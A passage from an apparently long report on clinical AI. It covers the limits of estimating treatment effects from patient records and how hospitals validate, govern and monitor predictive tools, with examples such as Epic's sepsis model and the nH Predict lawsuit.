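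*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's output and the final decision, to reveal harmful changes as well as helpful ones. But asking for an initial decision may change how clinicians use the output, so some of them should see it without recording one first.

Realistic error rates make such a study large. To estimate a c of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, researchers need roughly

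0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 246

wrong outputs. If 1 output in 100 is wrong, doctors would have to work through about 24,600 cases, and more if some doctors are consistently more careful than others. This is probably why experiments plant so many errors. A compromise would be to test several error rates and see whether c falls as errors become rarer.

The second part would be a randomised trial in real care, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, much like the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. Readmission is common enough to make this practical. Detecting a drop from 18% to 16% with the usual 80% power would take about 5,500 patients in each group, before allowing for similarities among patients of the same doctor. This part should exclude the exploratory hypotheses, because doctors would otherwise be changing real patients' drugs based on untested claims.

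## Can patient records show which treatment would work?

Someone has to check whether a causal hypothesis is true before a doctor changes a patient's drug because of it. A randomised trial is the most reliable test, but it can take years, and the system can produce new hypotheses for every patient. Patient records are cheap and already exist. Researchers have developed careful methods for estimating treatment effects from these records and compared many of the estimates with trial results.

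### Why a false hypothesis can look true

Take the hypothesis that stopping the second diuretic would lower the woman's chance of readmission, and assume that a real pattern lies behind it. In the records, patients who stopped the drug came back less often. The drug could still be harmless or even helpful, because other things can produce the same pattern:

- Confounding is at work, because doctors add the drug for the sickest patients.
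- The effect came before the cause. A patient gains fluid at home for five days, her family doctor adds the drug on day 6, and she is back in hospital on day 8. The fluid led to the prescription, but in the record the drug comes first.
- The records leave some patients out. If people on two diuretics see a specialist inside the network and return there when they get worse, while others go elsewhere, the network's data will contain more of the first group's readmissions.
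- The pattern arose by chance, and the software found it because it made thousands of comparisons.

An analysis can mishandle timing even when every date is right. Suppose 1,000 patients go home on a drug that has no effect, and 180 of them return to hospital within 30 days, 90 in each half of the month. On day 15, doctors stop the drug in half of the 910 patients still at home. Of the 455 who stop, 45 (10%) return later. An analyst who puts everyone else in the comparison group counts 135 returns among 545 patients (25%). Stopping looks protective only because patients had to stay out of hospital for 15 days to have the chance to stop the drug. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, and it would also make the clinic visit look protective in simulated futures.

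Making many comparisons also produces false findings by chance. A system that compares 300 drugs with 40 outcomes makes 12,000 comparisons. If 100 of them reflect real effects, and the system has an 80% chance of detecting each one, it would report about 80 real effects and 595 false ones at the usual 5% significance threshold. A stricter threshold would remove most of the false findings due to chance, but not those due to confounding, which become more statistically significant as the number of records grows.

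### Graph search and its limits

One common kind of graph-search program starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes a line if the two variables are unrelated among patients who match on some of the other variables. It then turns lines into arrows where the pattern allows only one direction.

Three variables are enough to show the difficulty: whether a patient takes the second diuretic (D), whether her kidneys work poorly (K), and whether she returns to hospital (R). In invented records, patients on the drug return more often, but among patients with the same kidney function the drug makes no difference, so the program removes the line between D and R from its graph. Two graphs still fit both the records and the order of events: kidney function may affect both whether she takes the drug and whether she returns (D ← K → R), or the drug may affect kidney function, which then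 affects whether she returns (D → K → R).

| Graph | Meaning | Would stopping the drug help? |
|---|---|---|
| D → K → R | The drug damages the kidneys, and the damage leads to readmission | Yes |
| D ← K → R | Kidney disease leads doctors to add the drug and also leads to readmission | No |

The two graphs fit patient records equally well. If the drug damages the kidneys, the probability of any combination of D, K and R is P(D) × P(K | D) × P(R | K). If kidney disease leads to the drug, it is P(K) × P(D | K) × P(R | K). In both cases the first two factors multiply to P(D, K), so no number of records can distinguish the graphs.

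Standard search programs therefore return a set of graphs, called a Markov equivalence class. For this reason, *FoundCause* (2026) excluded four such programs from a test of deciding whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Some patterns in the data do determine which way the arrows point. If the drug and readmission were unrelated overall but related among patients with the same kidney function, only a graph in which both affect the kidneys would fit. Dates also help, since a kidney test result from before the first dose can't be an effect of the drug. But a record shows when someone entered a diagnosis, and the disease may have started much earlier.

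An unmeasured cause is a more serious problem. For example, frailty may lead doctors to add a diuretic and may also make readmission more likely, but not appear in the coded record. The drug and readmission then stay associated whatever the program holds fixed, and a program that assumes it has every common cause will infer a direct link between them. A hidden cause can also cancel out a real benefit in the data, so that the program removes a link it should have kept. Some programs allow for hidden causes, but they often leave the direction of causation undecided. The model in *FoundCause* was trained to detect hidden causes using only artificial data, so its reliability on a hospital's data depends on how closely they resemble the training data.

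The search can also be unstable. Zahoor, Liò and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating probabilistic trees and causal networks for clinical and epidemiological data*, note that the graph may change when someone reorders the columns of the data. They build many graphs, keep the arrows that appear often, and do not claim to recover the true structure with certainty. This deals with the instability, but a confounded arrow would probably appear in most of the graphs and be kept. Their method predicted outcomes about as well as ordinary models in three datasets, but this does not test whether the arrows are correct, because the two kidney graphs would also predict equally well.

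### Imitating a trial with records

Estimating a single effect is a more modest aim than drawing a whole graph, and it has a better record. The analyst describes the randomised trial that would answer the question, known as the target trial, and then selects the patients, treatments and dates that match it. Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, list what the description must contain. For the diuretic, it might read:

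- Population: adults with heart failure and moderate kidney disease who take two diuretics on the day they leave hospital.
- Intervention: stop the second diuretic that day.
- Control: continue it at the same dose.
- Outcome: readmission or death within 30 days.
- Time: follow-up starts on the day of discharge in both groups.

The system's one-line hypothesis specifies almost none of this. The outcome has to include death, because a patient who dies at home cannot return to hospital. The common starting day prevents the immortal time bias in the earlier example, provided the analyst groups patients by what happened on that day.

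The estimate then rests on three assumptions. No unmeasured confounding means that, among patients who are alike in everything the analyst adjusts for, the choice of treatment was as good as random. Overlap means that every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment. Feng and colleagues give the example of a protocol that always starts dialysis when creatinine, a kidney test, is above 3.0, which leaves no untreated patients above that level to compare. Consistency means that the treatment in the records is the treatment in question. Comet's records contain no doses, so a patient who halved her diuretic would look the same in them as one who changed nothing. According to Doutreligne and colleagues, only overlap can be tested from the data.

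If the assumptions hold, the analyst can compare treated with untreated patients within each group x, and average over the groups in the proportions of the whole population:

P(Y = 1 | do(T = t)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | T = t, X = x) × P(X = x).

The invented risks used earlier for the second diuretic illustrate how much this can change. Here, half of the 2,000 patients are sicker, and the record shows which ones.

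| Patients who returned to hospital | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 168 of 800 (21%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| More stable patients | 12 of 200 (6%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| Everyone, crude | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 124 of 1,000 (12.4%) |
| Everyone, adjusted | 13.5% | 19% |

The crude comparison suggests that the drug raises the risk by 5.6 percentage points. Adjusting for severity, with both groups weighted equally because they are the same size, shows that the drug lowers it by 5.5 points.

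But real records rarely show severity this clearly. Suppose the analyst has only a blood test that sorts patients into sicker and more stable. The test misclassifies the same share of patients in both groups, whether or not they take the drug.

| What the analyst can adjust for | Risk with the drug | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0% | 12.4% |
| A test that sorts 80% of patients correctly | 16.8% | 14.1% |
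| A test that sorts 90% correctly | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Severity itself | 13.5% | 19.0% |

After adjustment for severity, the drug still appears harmful with the 80% test and appears to do almost nothing with the 90% test. An analyst could truthfully report that she had adjusted for severity and still advise patients to stop a drug that helps them.

### Treatments that respond to the patient

Doctors also change diuretic doses as a patient's condition changes, and ordinary statistical adjustment can't handle this. Suppose the drug lowers the share of patients who gain weight in the first week from 50% to 20%. Patients who gain weight have a 30% risk of returning to the hospital, and the others have a 10% risk. The drug then lowers the overall risk from 20% to 14%. Among patients with the same weight change, though, the drug makes no difference to the risk, so an analyst who adjusts for weight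 will conclude that it doesn't work. If she ignores weight, her comparison of later doses will be biased, because doctors use weight to decide on the next dose.

Statisticians developed g-methods for this situation. For a decision at discharge (a₀), a weight change L and a second decision a week later (a₁), one of these methods calculates

P(Y = 1 | do(a₀, a₁)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | a₀, L = l, a₁) × P(L = l | a₀),

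here without the patient's starting characteristics. The factor P(L = l | a₀) lets weight respond to the discharge decision, while the other factor compares later decisions among patients with the same weight change. The assumptions now have to hold at every decision. With months of dose changes, few patients will have followed any particular sequence, and each change may have had a reason that nobody recorded.

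### How closely the estimates match trials

The best-known test of these methods is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that imitated 32 randomised trials using American insurance claims. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* reports that the researchers chose trials that mattered to regulators and had treatments, outcomes and entry criteria they could find in the claims. Their estimated effects had a correlation of 0.82 with those in the trials, where 1 would be perfect. For the 16 trials they could imitate most closely, the correlation was 0.93.

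*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a review by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), covers a wider and less carefully chosen set of 106 comparisons. The correlation between observational and trial results was only 0.58, though it rose to 0.83 for the 62 comparisons in which the observational study imitated the trial more closely. On average the observational estimates were neither too high nor too low, but 31% fell outside the trial's 95% confidence interval. An older analysis of 29 reviews, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, also found little difference on average, but in 17.6% of comparisons the observational and trial results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

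Good study design clearly matters. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish study that imitated a trial of when to start dialysis and got a result consistent with the trial's. Conventional analyses with timing errors found the opposite association.

Even so, the good correlations probably overstate how well these methods would judge the system's hypotheses. All the imitations in the review came after the trial, so the researchers could have known the result, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, by Hemkens and colleagues, of 16 studies that used routine records and were published before the corresponding trials. Those studies markedly exaggerated the benefits of treatment. The system's hypotheses would also be judged before any trial. Researchers also tend to imitate trials of treatments that there was already good reason to test,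 while the system searches thousands of possibilities.

### One question analysed many ways

Doutreligne and colleagues show how much a result can depend on the analyst's choices. They asked whether adding albumin, a blood protein, to the usual intravenous fluids reduces deaths among patients with sepsis. Pooled trials had found no clear effect on deaths within 28 days (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08). The researchers used the records of about 18,000 intensive-care patients in Boston, 3,559 of whom received albumin. Those patients were sicker by most measures, and 80% needed vasopressors, compared with 42% of the others. The researchers then varied one choice in the analysis at a time.

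| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Count albumin started within 72 hours instead of 24 | Albumin looks much more beneficial, because patients had to survive long enough to get it |
| Leave out the other drugs patients received | Little or no change |
| Leave out laboratory results and similar measurements | Sizeable bias |
| Use linear models | Albumin seems to reduce deaths |
| Use random forests, which allow for more complicated relationships | No effect, as in the trials |

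A sensible analyst could have made several of these choices and reported that albumin saves lives. The researchers could recognise the better analyses because trials had already answered the question. An earlier version of the paper, *Causal Thinking for Decision Making on EHR* (2023), says that the published evidence made it reasonable to select the random forests. Choosing between two analyses of the second diuretic in this way would require a trial to compare them with.

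They then looked for groups of patients who might benefit, and found better results in patients with septic shock, people over 60 and men. One trial supports the finding on septic shock. Their average result matches the trials, but that does not confirm the findings on age and sex. An estimate for a single patient would need still more support.

### Simulated futures under a chosen treatment

Trajectory models face the same difficulties when someone simulates a treatment by adding it to the patient's record. Lyu and colleagues point out that such a simulation is a g-method, so it depends on the same assumptions. They tested theirs by imitating two trials in intensive care. In the ROSE trial, a muscle relaxant for severe lung failure did not change mortality, and the simulation gave the same result. In RECOVERY, the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients by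 about a third (rate ratio 0.64), but the simulation gave a risk ratio of 0.95, with an interval consistent with no effect. The agreement on ROSE is weak evidence that the simulation works, because no drug in either imitation changed the simulated risk of death by more than 2.5 percentage points. The comparison with RECOVERY is also imperfect, because the model did not have coronavirus test results.

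More conventional methods did no better on the same records, so the problem probably lies more in what hospitals record than in the simulator. Lyu and colleagues fitted a decision-tree model for comparison. It estimated that norepinephrine lowers the chance of an adequate next blood pressure reading by 14.7 percentage points, even though the drug raises blood pressure. For insulin and high potassium, they found only 113 stays in which both giving and withholding the drug were plausible.

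HealthFormer did better, getting the direction of effect right in every comparison with a trial. But a doctor choosing between two drugs needs to know which works better, and some of HealthFormer's errors matter for that choice. The table shows average falls from the starting value.

| Drug and measurement | Simulated fall | Fall in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 24.7% | 46% |
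| Atorvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 25.1% | 37% |
| Ramipril, systolic blood pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| Amlodipine, systolic blood pressure | 7.9% | 7.5% |

A doctor relying on the simulated effects would judge the two statins equally strong, although rosuvastatin was clearly stronger in the trial that tested both. The doctor would also prefer ramipril to amlodipine, while the trials suggest the opposite. That evidence is less conclusive because the two drugs were tested in different trials with different patients. In a separate simulation, the model ranked five cholesterol treatments in the published order of strength. Lutsker and colleagues attribute the statin errors partly to training data that do not separate moderate from intensive doses. They do not present HealthFormer as a causal model, and they describe its simulated treatment courses as candidates for prospective evaluation.

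Other tests are easier than working out treatment effects from real hospital records. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues recovered a known drug effect in artificial patients, but they either compared the same patients with and without treatment or assigned treatment by scrambling each patient's identification number, which is as good as random. Neither design has the confounding found in hospital records. *Admissible Diffusion for Multimodal Interventional Trajectories* (2026) sets a harder task by taking 11,308 real intensive-care stays and adding invented outcomes and an invented treatment that depends on the patient's condition. The paper states that this does not estimate the effects of actual treatments. The researchers also wrote the rule for giving the treatment, whereas a doctor's reasons may not appear in the record.

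Research on medical world models, systems that learn how a patient's state changes over time, is still at an early stage. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of such a model. Most of the work they reviewed was retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical.

### The case for causal machine learning

The best argument for continuing is that trials leave many questions open. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that estimate how a treatment's effect varies between patients. Trials usually report one average effect and may exclude pregnant women, people with rare diseases or patients like the woman with heart failure, but records include many such people. Some questions will never be tested in a trial. For example, researchers cannot normally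 assign people to hospital at random, so one group used causal machine learning to estimate how hospitalisation affects suicide risk.

These methods can also handle whole records and complicated relationships, which would have helped in the albumin analysis. But Feuerriegel and colleagues say the methods mostly improve how analysts answer a question rather than expand the range of questions they can answer. The new methods need the same assumptions as the old ones, and hidden confounding can still reverse the sign of an estimate.

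To estimate treatment effects reliably from patient records, analysts should state their assumptions, register the protocol in advance, report uncertainty and compare their estimates with trials where they can. They should also run checks designed to expose errors, although a method can pass all of them and still be wrong. For example, if analysts replace the real treatment with a random one, the estimated effect should disappear.

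When analysts cannot rule out a hidden cause, they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result. The method dates from a 1959 study of smoking. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a hidden cause could explain the whole difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name a plausible one. In the diuretic example, the crude risks of 18% and 12.4% have a ratio of 1.45. A hidden cause would need to be at least 1.45 times as common among patients taking the drug, and severe illness was four times as common. A hidden cause can therefore explain a small effect in records much more easily than a large one.

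Defenders of trajectory models expect richer records to reduce confounding. Lyu and colleagues propose adding doctors' notes and images, which seems likely to help because these contain some of the reasoning that codes omit. They also accept that any model trained only on observational records may still be confounded, and suggest anchoring it to trials and pharmacology.

### What a hypothesis needs before it may affect a patient

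How much evidence a hypothesis needs should depend on what someone would do because of it. A suggestion to repeat a kidney test needs little support. A suggestion to stop a drug that may be keeping fluid out of the woman's lungs needs a great deal. For a change of treatment that could cause serious harm, a reasonable standard would be:

| Evidence | What the hypothesis may affect |
|---|---|
| An association, a graph-search arrow or a simulation | Nothing outside the research workspace |
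| A registered target-trial analysis, on records that did not produce the hypothesis, with checks for hidden confounding | Whether researchers study it further |
| The same result in other health systems, from a method that reproduces known trials in similar patients | Whether someone runs a trial |
| A randomised trial in patients like her | Her treatment |

The checks should include opposite treatments, because these exposed the failure in Lyu and colleagues' simulator even though it had reproduced the known side effects correctly. Warnings of harm can justify an exception to the last step, because confounding is often weaker for side effects and it would be wrong to wait for a trial while a drug injured people. Even then, a specialist should examine the evidence before the software shows the warning on the ward.

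The trial would need about 1,300 patients who stop the second diuretic and 1,300 who continue it to detect a fall in readmissions from 18% to 14% with 80% power. Researchers would also have to monitor patients for fluid in the lungs and deaths, and be ready to end the trial early. Most exploratory hypotheses will never justify a trial like this.

The wider dispute over whether models can learn treatment effects from records should be tested on trials whose results nobody knows yet. Researchers could choose 50 such trials, have the system predict each result, and lock the predictions away until the trials end. Lutsker and colleagues also call for comparisons with future trials. The set should include treatments that turn out not to work, since a model that always predicts a benefit would otherwise score well. If 45 of the 50 predictions were correct, the true success rate would probably lie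 between 78% and 97%. Some of the trials should test stopping a drug, because correctly predicting the effects of starting a cholesterol drug would be little evidence that the system can predict what happens when a patient with a weak heart and weak kidneys stops taking a diuretic.

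## Do rules and procedures hold once the system is in use?

Most exploratory hypotheses will never be tested in a trial, so a hospital needs a rule against changing a patient's drugs because of them. It also needs rules for using the forecasts. AHRQ ranks policies and training among the weaker safety measures, but hospitals depend on them to prevent any misuse that happens outside the software, such as a doctor treating a forecast of 18% as permission to cancel a clinic visit.

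### Stating the intended use and approving new ones

The other procedures all depend on the intended-use statement, because the people who validate the system, train its users and audit it have to know which use they are checking. "To support discharge planning" is too vague, since cancelling a clinic visit is also discharge planning. A useful statement names the output, the users, the patients and the decisions, including the decisions that the output must not affect:

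> The readmission forecast helps ward doctors and discharge coordinators find adults with heart failure who may need more than the usual follow-up. Staff must not use it to reduce or cancel care, to choose drugs or doses, or to decide what an insurer will pay for.

People soon find new uses for a score they already have. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the US certification programme for health-record software, surveys hospitals about predictive AI. Among hospitals with these tools, the share using them for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, and about 45% used them to recommend treatments.

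A hospital can require approval for each new use. The applicant would state which decision the output will affect, who will act on it and what evidence shows that the action helps. A ward manager's bed plan would pass easily, but the rule that gives an extra dose of diuretic above 15% would fail for lack of evidence. *The EM Physician's AI Stack* (He, 2026), an article for emergency physicians, proposes a similar sorting into uses that are appropriate now, those that need local governance, and those to keep out of clinical work until someone has validated them.

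The approval rule fails when people don't realise they have started using the system in a new way. For example, a nurse who stops phoning patients with a forecast below 10% probably thinks she is managing her time.

### nH Predict

A tool's stated purpose may do little to determine how people use it, as a dispute over an American insurer's forecasting tool shows. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that nH Predict, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. A company spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that the tool helps staff tell families and providers what care a patient may need and does not determine coverage.

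A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that the company used the forecast to deny coverage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle. Potter writes that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

Even an accurate forecast of length of stay would be a bad limit on coverage. It describes how long similar patients typically stayed, and some of them stayed longer because they needed to.

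Staff targets could turn such a forecast into a limit without any change to the software. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the news site STAT that managers told clinical employees to keep stays within 1% of the projected days. Potter adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a patient with a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours. If managers applied the target to an employee's average, a short stay could offset a long one, but the employee would still have a reason to resist long stays.

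The "90% error rate" often quoted against nH Predict is weaker evidence. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. For 100,000 denials, that would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and we would not know whether the other 99,800 denials were correct.

No court has decided whether the central allegation is true. The judge dismissed several claims but let two contract claims proceed, because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing alone does not prove that the forecast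 caused the increase. The order requires UnitedHealth to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. Those records may show whether staff and physicians actually made the decisions, as the plan documents promised.

The trial is at least a year away. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set the trial-ready date at about 6 December 2027. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, it postponed one expert deadline by a month and asked both sides to propose changes to the others, so the class-action and trial dates may change too. The court also let UnitedHealth add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs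 had opposed this in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

### Local validation and the Epic sepsis model

Local validation means testing the system on the hospital's own patients before anyone acts on its outputs. The software runs silently for some months, and an analyst compares its forecasts with what happened. With 600 forecasts averaging 18%, the hospital could detect an average error of more than about 3 percentage points. For 60 patients with both heart failure and kidney disease, the margin would be about 10 points, so a small hospital may have to pool its data with others.

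Epic's sepsis model shows why this step matters. Hundreds of American hospitals and health systems were already using it in 2021, when researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test based on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that the model ranked patients correctly 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's fact sheet.

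Part of the gap is probably due to the researchers leaving out scores from after a clinician had intervened. A model whose score rises once a doctor orders antibiotics will look accurate but give her no warning. The ETHOS forecast similarly rose when a doctor ordered a lactate test. The researchers and Epic also defined sepsis differently. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers objects that Epic relied on billing codes alone.

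Later studies suggested that no single figure could describe the model's accuracy. Across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several other conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A cancer centre that relied on another hospital's validation would therefore have overestimated the model's accuracy for its own patients.

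Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out. The company also told Becker's Hospital Review that each hospital chooses the score at which alerts appear. The new version seems better at ranking patients. AI CERTs' *Hospitals Grapple With AI Health Accuracy Crisis*, a vendor's page, gives AUROC scores of 0.82 to 0.92 at four hospitals. But at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct, or about three to seven false alarms for each correct one. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) conclude that the model gives some advance warning, but false alarms may limit its usefulness unless hospitals choose the threshold carefully.

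The problem extends to readmission forecasts. Researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 outside tests of Epic's tools, covering 2.3 million patients. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the review found average AUROC scores of 0.65 for sepsis, 0.70 for unplanned readmission and 0.79 for sudden deterioration, consistently lower than Epic's figures. Epic replied that most of the tests used its first-generation models. Comet's 0.770 for readmission is also Epic's own figure, so a hospital should be prepared to find a lower one.

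Some models do perform well at other sites. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960 for another sepsis model tested at four sites. A hospital could not have known in advance which of the two models would perform well on its own patients.

### A safety officer, a safety case, training and incident reports

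Someone needs the authority to refuse a use or switch the system off. In England, two NHS standards assign that responsibility. DCB0129 applies to the maker of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts it into use. The maker and the organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management. They must also each keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use in its setting.

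Two safety cases make sense because the maker and the hospital know different things. The maker can measure how often records in its test data lacked admissions to other hospitals. Only the hospital knows that its discharge team has two nurses and sends them to the patients with the highest scores.

The officer needs time for the work, access to the system's logs and enough standing to overrule a manager who wants to launch on schedule. The safety case also goes out of date, so it should be reopened whenever the maker retrains the model or another program starts using the scores. It could become mere paperwork, since its author works for the organisation that wants to use the system. Writing its claims so that data could disprove them helps prevent this. For example, "low-risk patients get as many clinic visits as before" is much easier to check than "staff understand the forecast".

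Training has to cover what the forecast assumes, and it should let staff practise on wrong outputs. The trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial still followed planted errors, so a hospital should not lower its risk estimate because of training unless it has measured the training's effect.

Incident reporting depends on staff noticing that the software played a part. When the woman with the incomplete record returns with fluid in her lungs, ward staff see an ordinary readmission. They won't report the false 5% unless someone looks up what the screen showed three weeks earlier. If the hospital group with four serious injuries a year recognised and reported one in four of them, it would average one report a year and receive none in about 37% of years. A year without reports is therefore poor evidence of safety. Reports become more useful if staff record on the form whether they saw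 a forecast, and the software automatically attaches the forecast and the model version.

### What to monitor

Monitoring can find harm that nobody reports. Two simple measures are the override rate, the share of outputs that clinicians reject, and the agreement rate, the share they accept. Neither means much alone, because 95% agreement can come from an excellent system or from clinicians who have stopped checking.

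Suppose reviewers audit 1,000 outputs and judge 10 of them wrong. Clinicians had rejected 5 of those 10, along with 40 of the 990 correct ones, so the override rate is 4.5%. A year later, clinicians reject only 1 of 10 wrong outputs and 44 of 990 correct ones. The override rate is still 4.5%, but c, the share of errors that clinicians catch, has fallen from 50% to 10%. Estimates from 10 errors are very rough, so reviewers should also look for cases where an error is likely, such as patients whose records from another hospital arrived after they went home.

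The team also needs to know whether treatment changed after launch. It can count clinic visits, nurse visits and stopped drugs in each band of predicted risk, and compare them with counts from the silent period, when the system made forecasts that doctors never saw. In the invented example below, a hospital makes this comparison for 800 discharges after launch.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Returns predicted | Actual returns | Had a clinic visit, before and after launch |
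|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (average 6%) | 400 | 24 | 40 | 80%, then 55% |
| Middle (average 18%) | 300 | 54 | 55 | 88%, then 87% |
| High (average 35%) | 100 | 35 | 26 | 90%, then 97% |
| All | 800 | 113 | 121 | 84%, then 72% |

The model predicted that 113 patients would return and 121 did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The problem is in the low-risk band, where patients lost many of their clinic visits and came back more often than predicted, probably because doctors took a low forecast as a reason to do less. High-risk patients came back less often than predicted, which may be due to their extra visits or to chance.

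The hospital would be misled if it looked only at accuracy. If the analyst ranks patients by these three bands, the AUROC falls from an expected 0.70 to 0.61. The hospital might respond by retraining the model, which would not restore the missing visits. In the radiotherapy example, by contrast, accuracy rose while more patients died. The hospital needs to interpret each band separately, because more returns than predicted among low-risk patients are a warning, while fewer than predicted among high-risk patients may mean that the system is helping.

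A suspension rule should fix the limit before launch, when nobody has a result to defend. If the low forecasts are right, the number of returns in that band varies around 24 with a standard deviation of

√(400 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 4.7.

The hospital could agree to hide low forecasts if more than 38 patients return, which is three standard deviations above the expected 24. Chance would rarely produce that many, and the 40 in the example would trigger the rule. Readmissions take 30 days to count, so a second limit, on the fall in clinic visits, would give earlier warning. The hospital also needs to name someone who can apply the rule, even on a Sunday. Staff need another way to plan follow-up, because a hospital that has dismantled its old method will be reluctant to switch off the system.

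### Doctors who stopped opening the tool

Procedures that rely on staff taking an extra step can weaken within weeks. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients over four weeks, during which one unit of a busy emergency department had the tool and a parallel unit did not. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events.

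Use of the tool still fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). A doctor with a 70% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 25% chance six hours later. Yesil attributes this to fatigue and workload. That is plausible, but doctors may also have different work late in a shift, such as finishing cases they have already assessed.

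The tool in the trial was optional, so the trial does not measure how often staff skip a required check. It still suggests that a hospital should test its procedures at the end of a night shift as well as on a weekday morning. If the safety case assumes that doctors open a second screen to see which records are missing, the log should record how often they do, hour by hour.

The same tool shows why monitoring needs a comparison group. In Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), the developers say it shortened admission time by an hour and waits for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. In the trial, patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were about 9 minutes faster with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial's measures are not identical to the developers', but its results give much less reason to credit the software.

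### How many hospitals check

Most American hospitals that use predictive tools report checking at least some of them. ONC's survey, with data from 2024, gives these figures for hospitals with predictive AI:

| Check | At least some models | All or most models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

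Few respondents said that their hospital did no monitoring. Most of those who did not report any said they didn't know whether it did any, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Three-quarters of hospitals also made more than one group or person accountable for evaluation, which may bring in more expertise but can leave nobody clearly responsible for switching a model off.

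An earlier study in *Health Affairs*, based on 2023 data, found less testing. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive AI models had checked their accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. ONC's 2023 figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their models are similar, at 63% and 44%, so the two sources probably agree.

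Both surveys may overstate how much hospitals check their predictive AI. Only about half of the hospitals invited answered ONC's 2024 survey, and a hospital could answer yes after one brief test. The published results also do not show how many hospitals track changes in treatment. Such tracking would have exposed the missing clinic visits in the example. Money probably affects which hospitals check, as Healthcare Dive notes. Only 37% of independent hospitals use predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. Independent hospitals that adopt it later may have fewer people to validate it.

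### US transparency rules for predictive tools

A hospital cannot validate a tool well without knowing how the maker built and tested it. Since January 2025, certified record software that includes predictive tools has had to show users 31 facts about each one, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These facts cover the tool's developer, funding, training data, validation, known risks and maintenance plans. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, shows that they also cover intended and out-of-scope uses. Makers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

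On 26 October 2026, ONC completed a rule called HTI-5, which will remove these requirements along with 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026) sets the effective date at 27 December, 60 days after publication, with some amendments following on 1 January 2027. ONC had proposed to cut 34 criteria. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back, but it kept the proposed removal of the AI disclosures.

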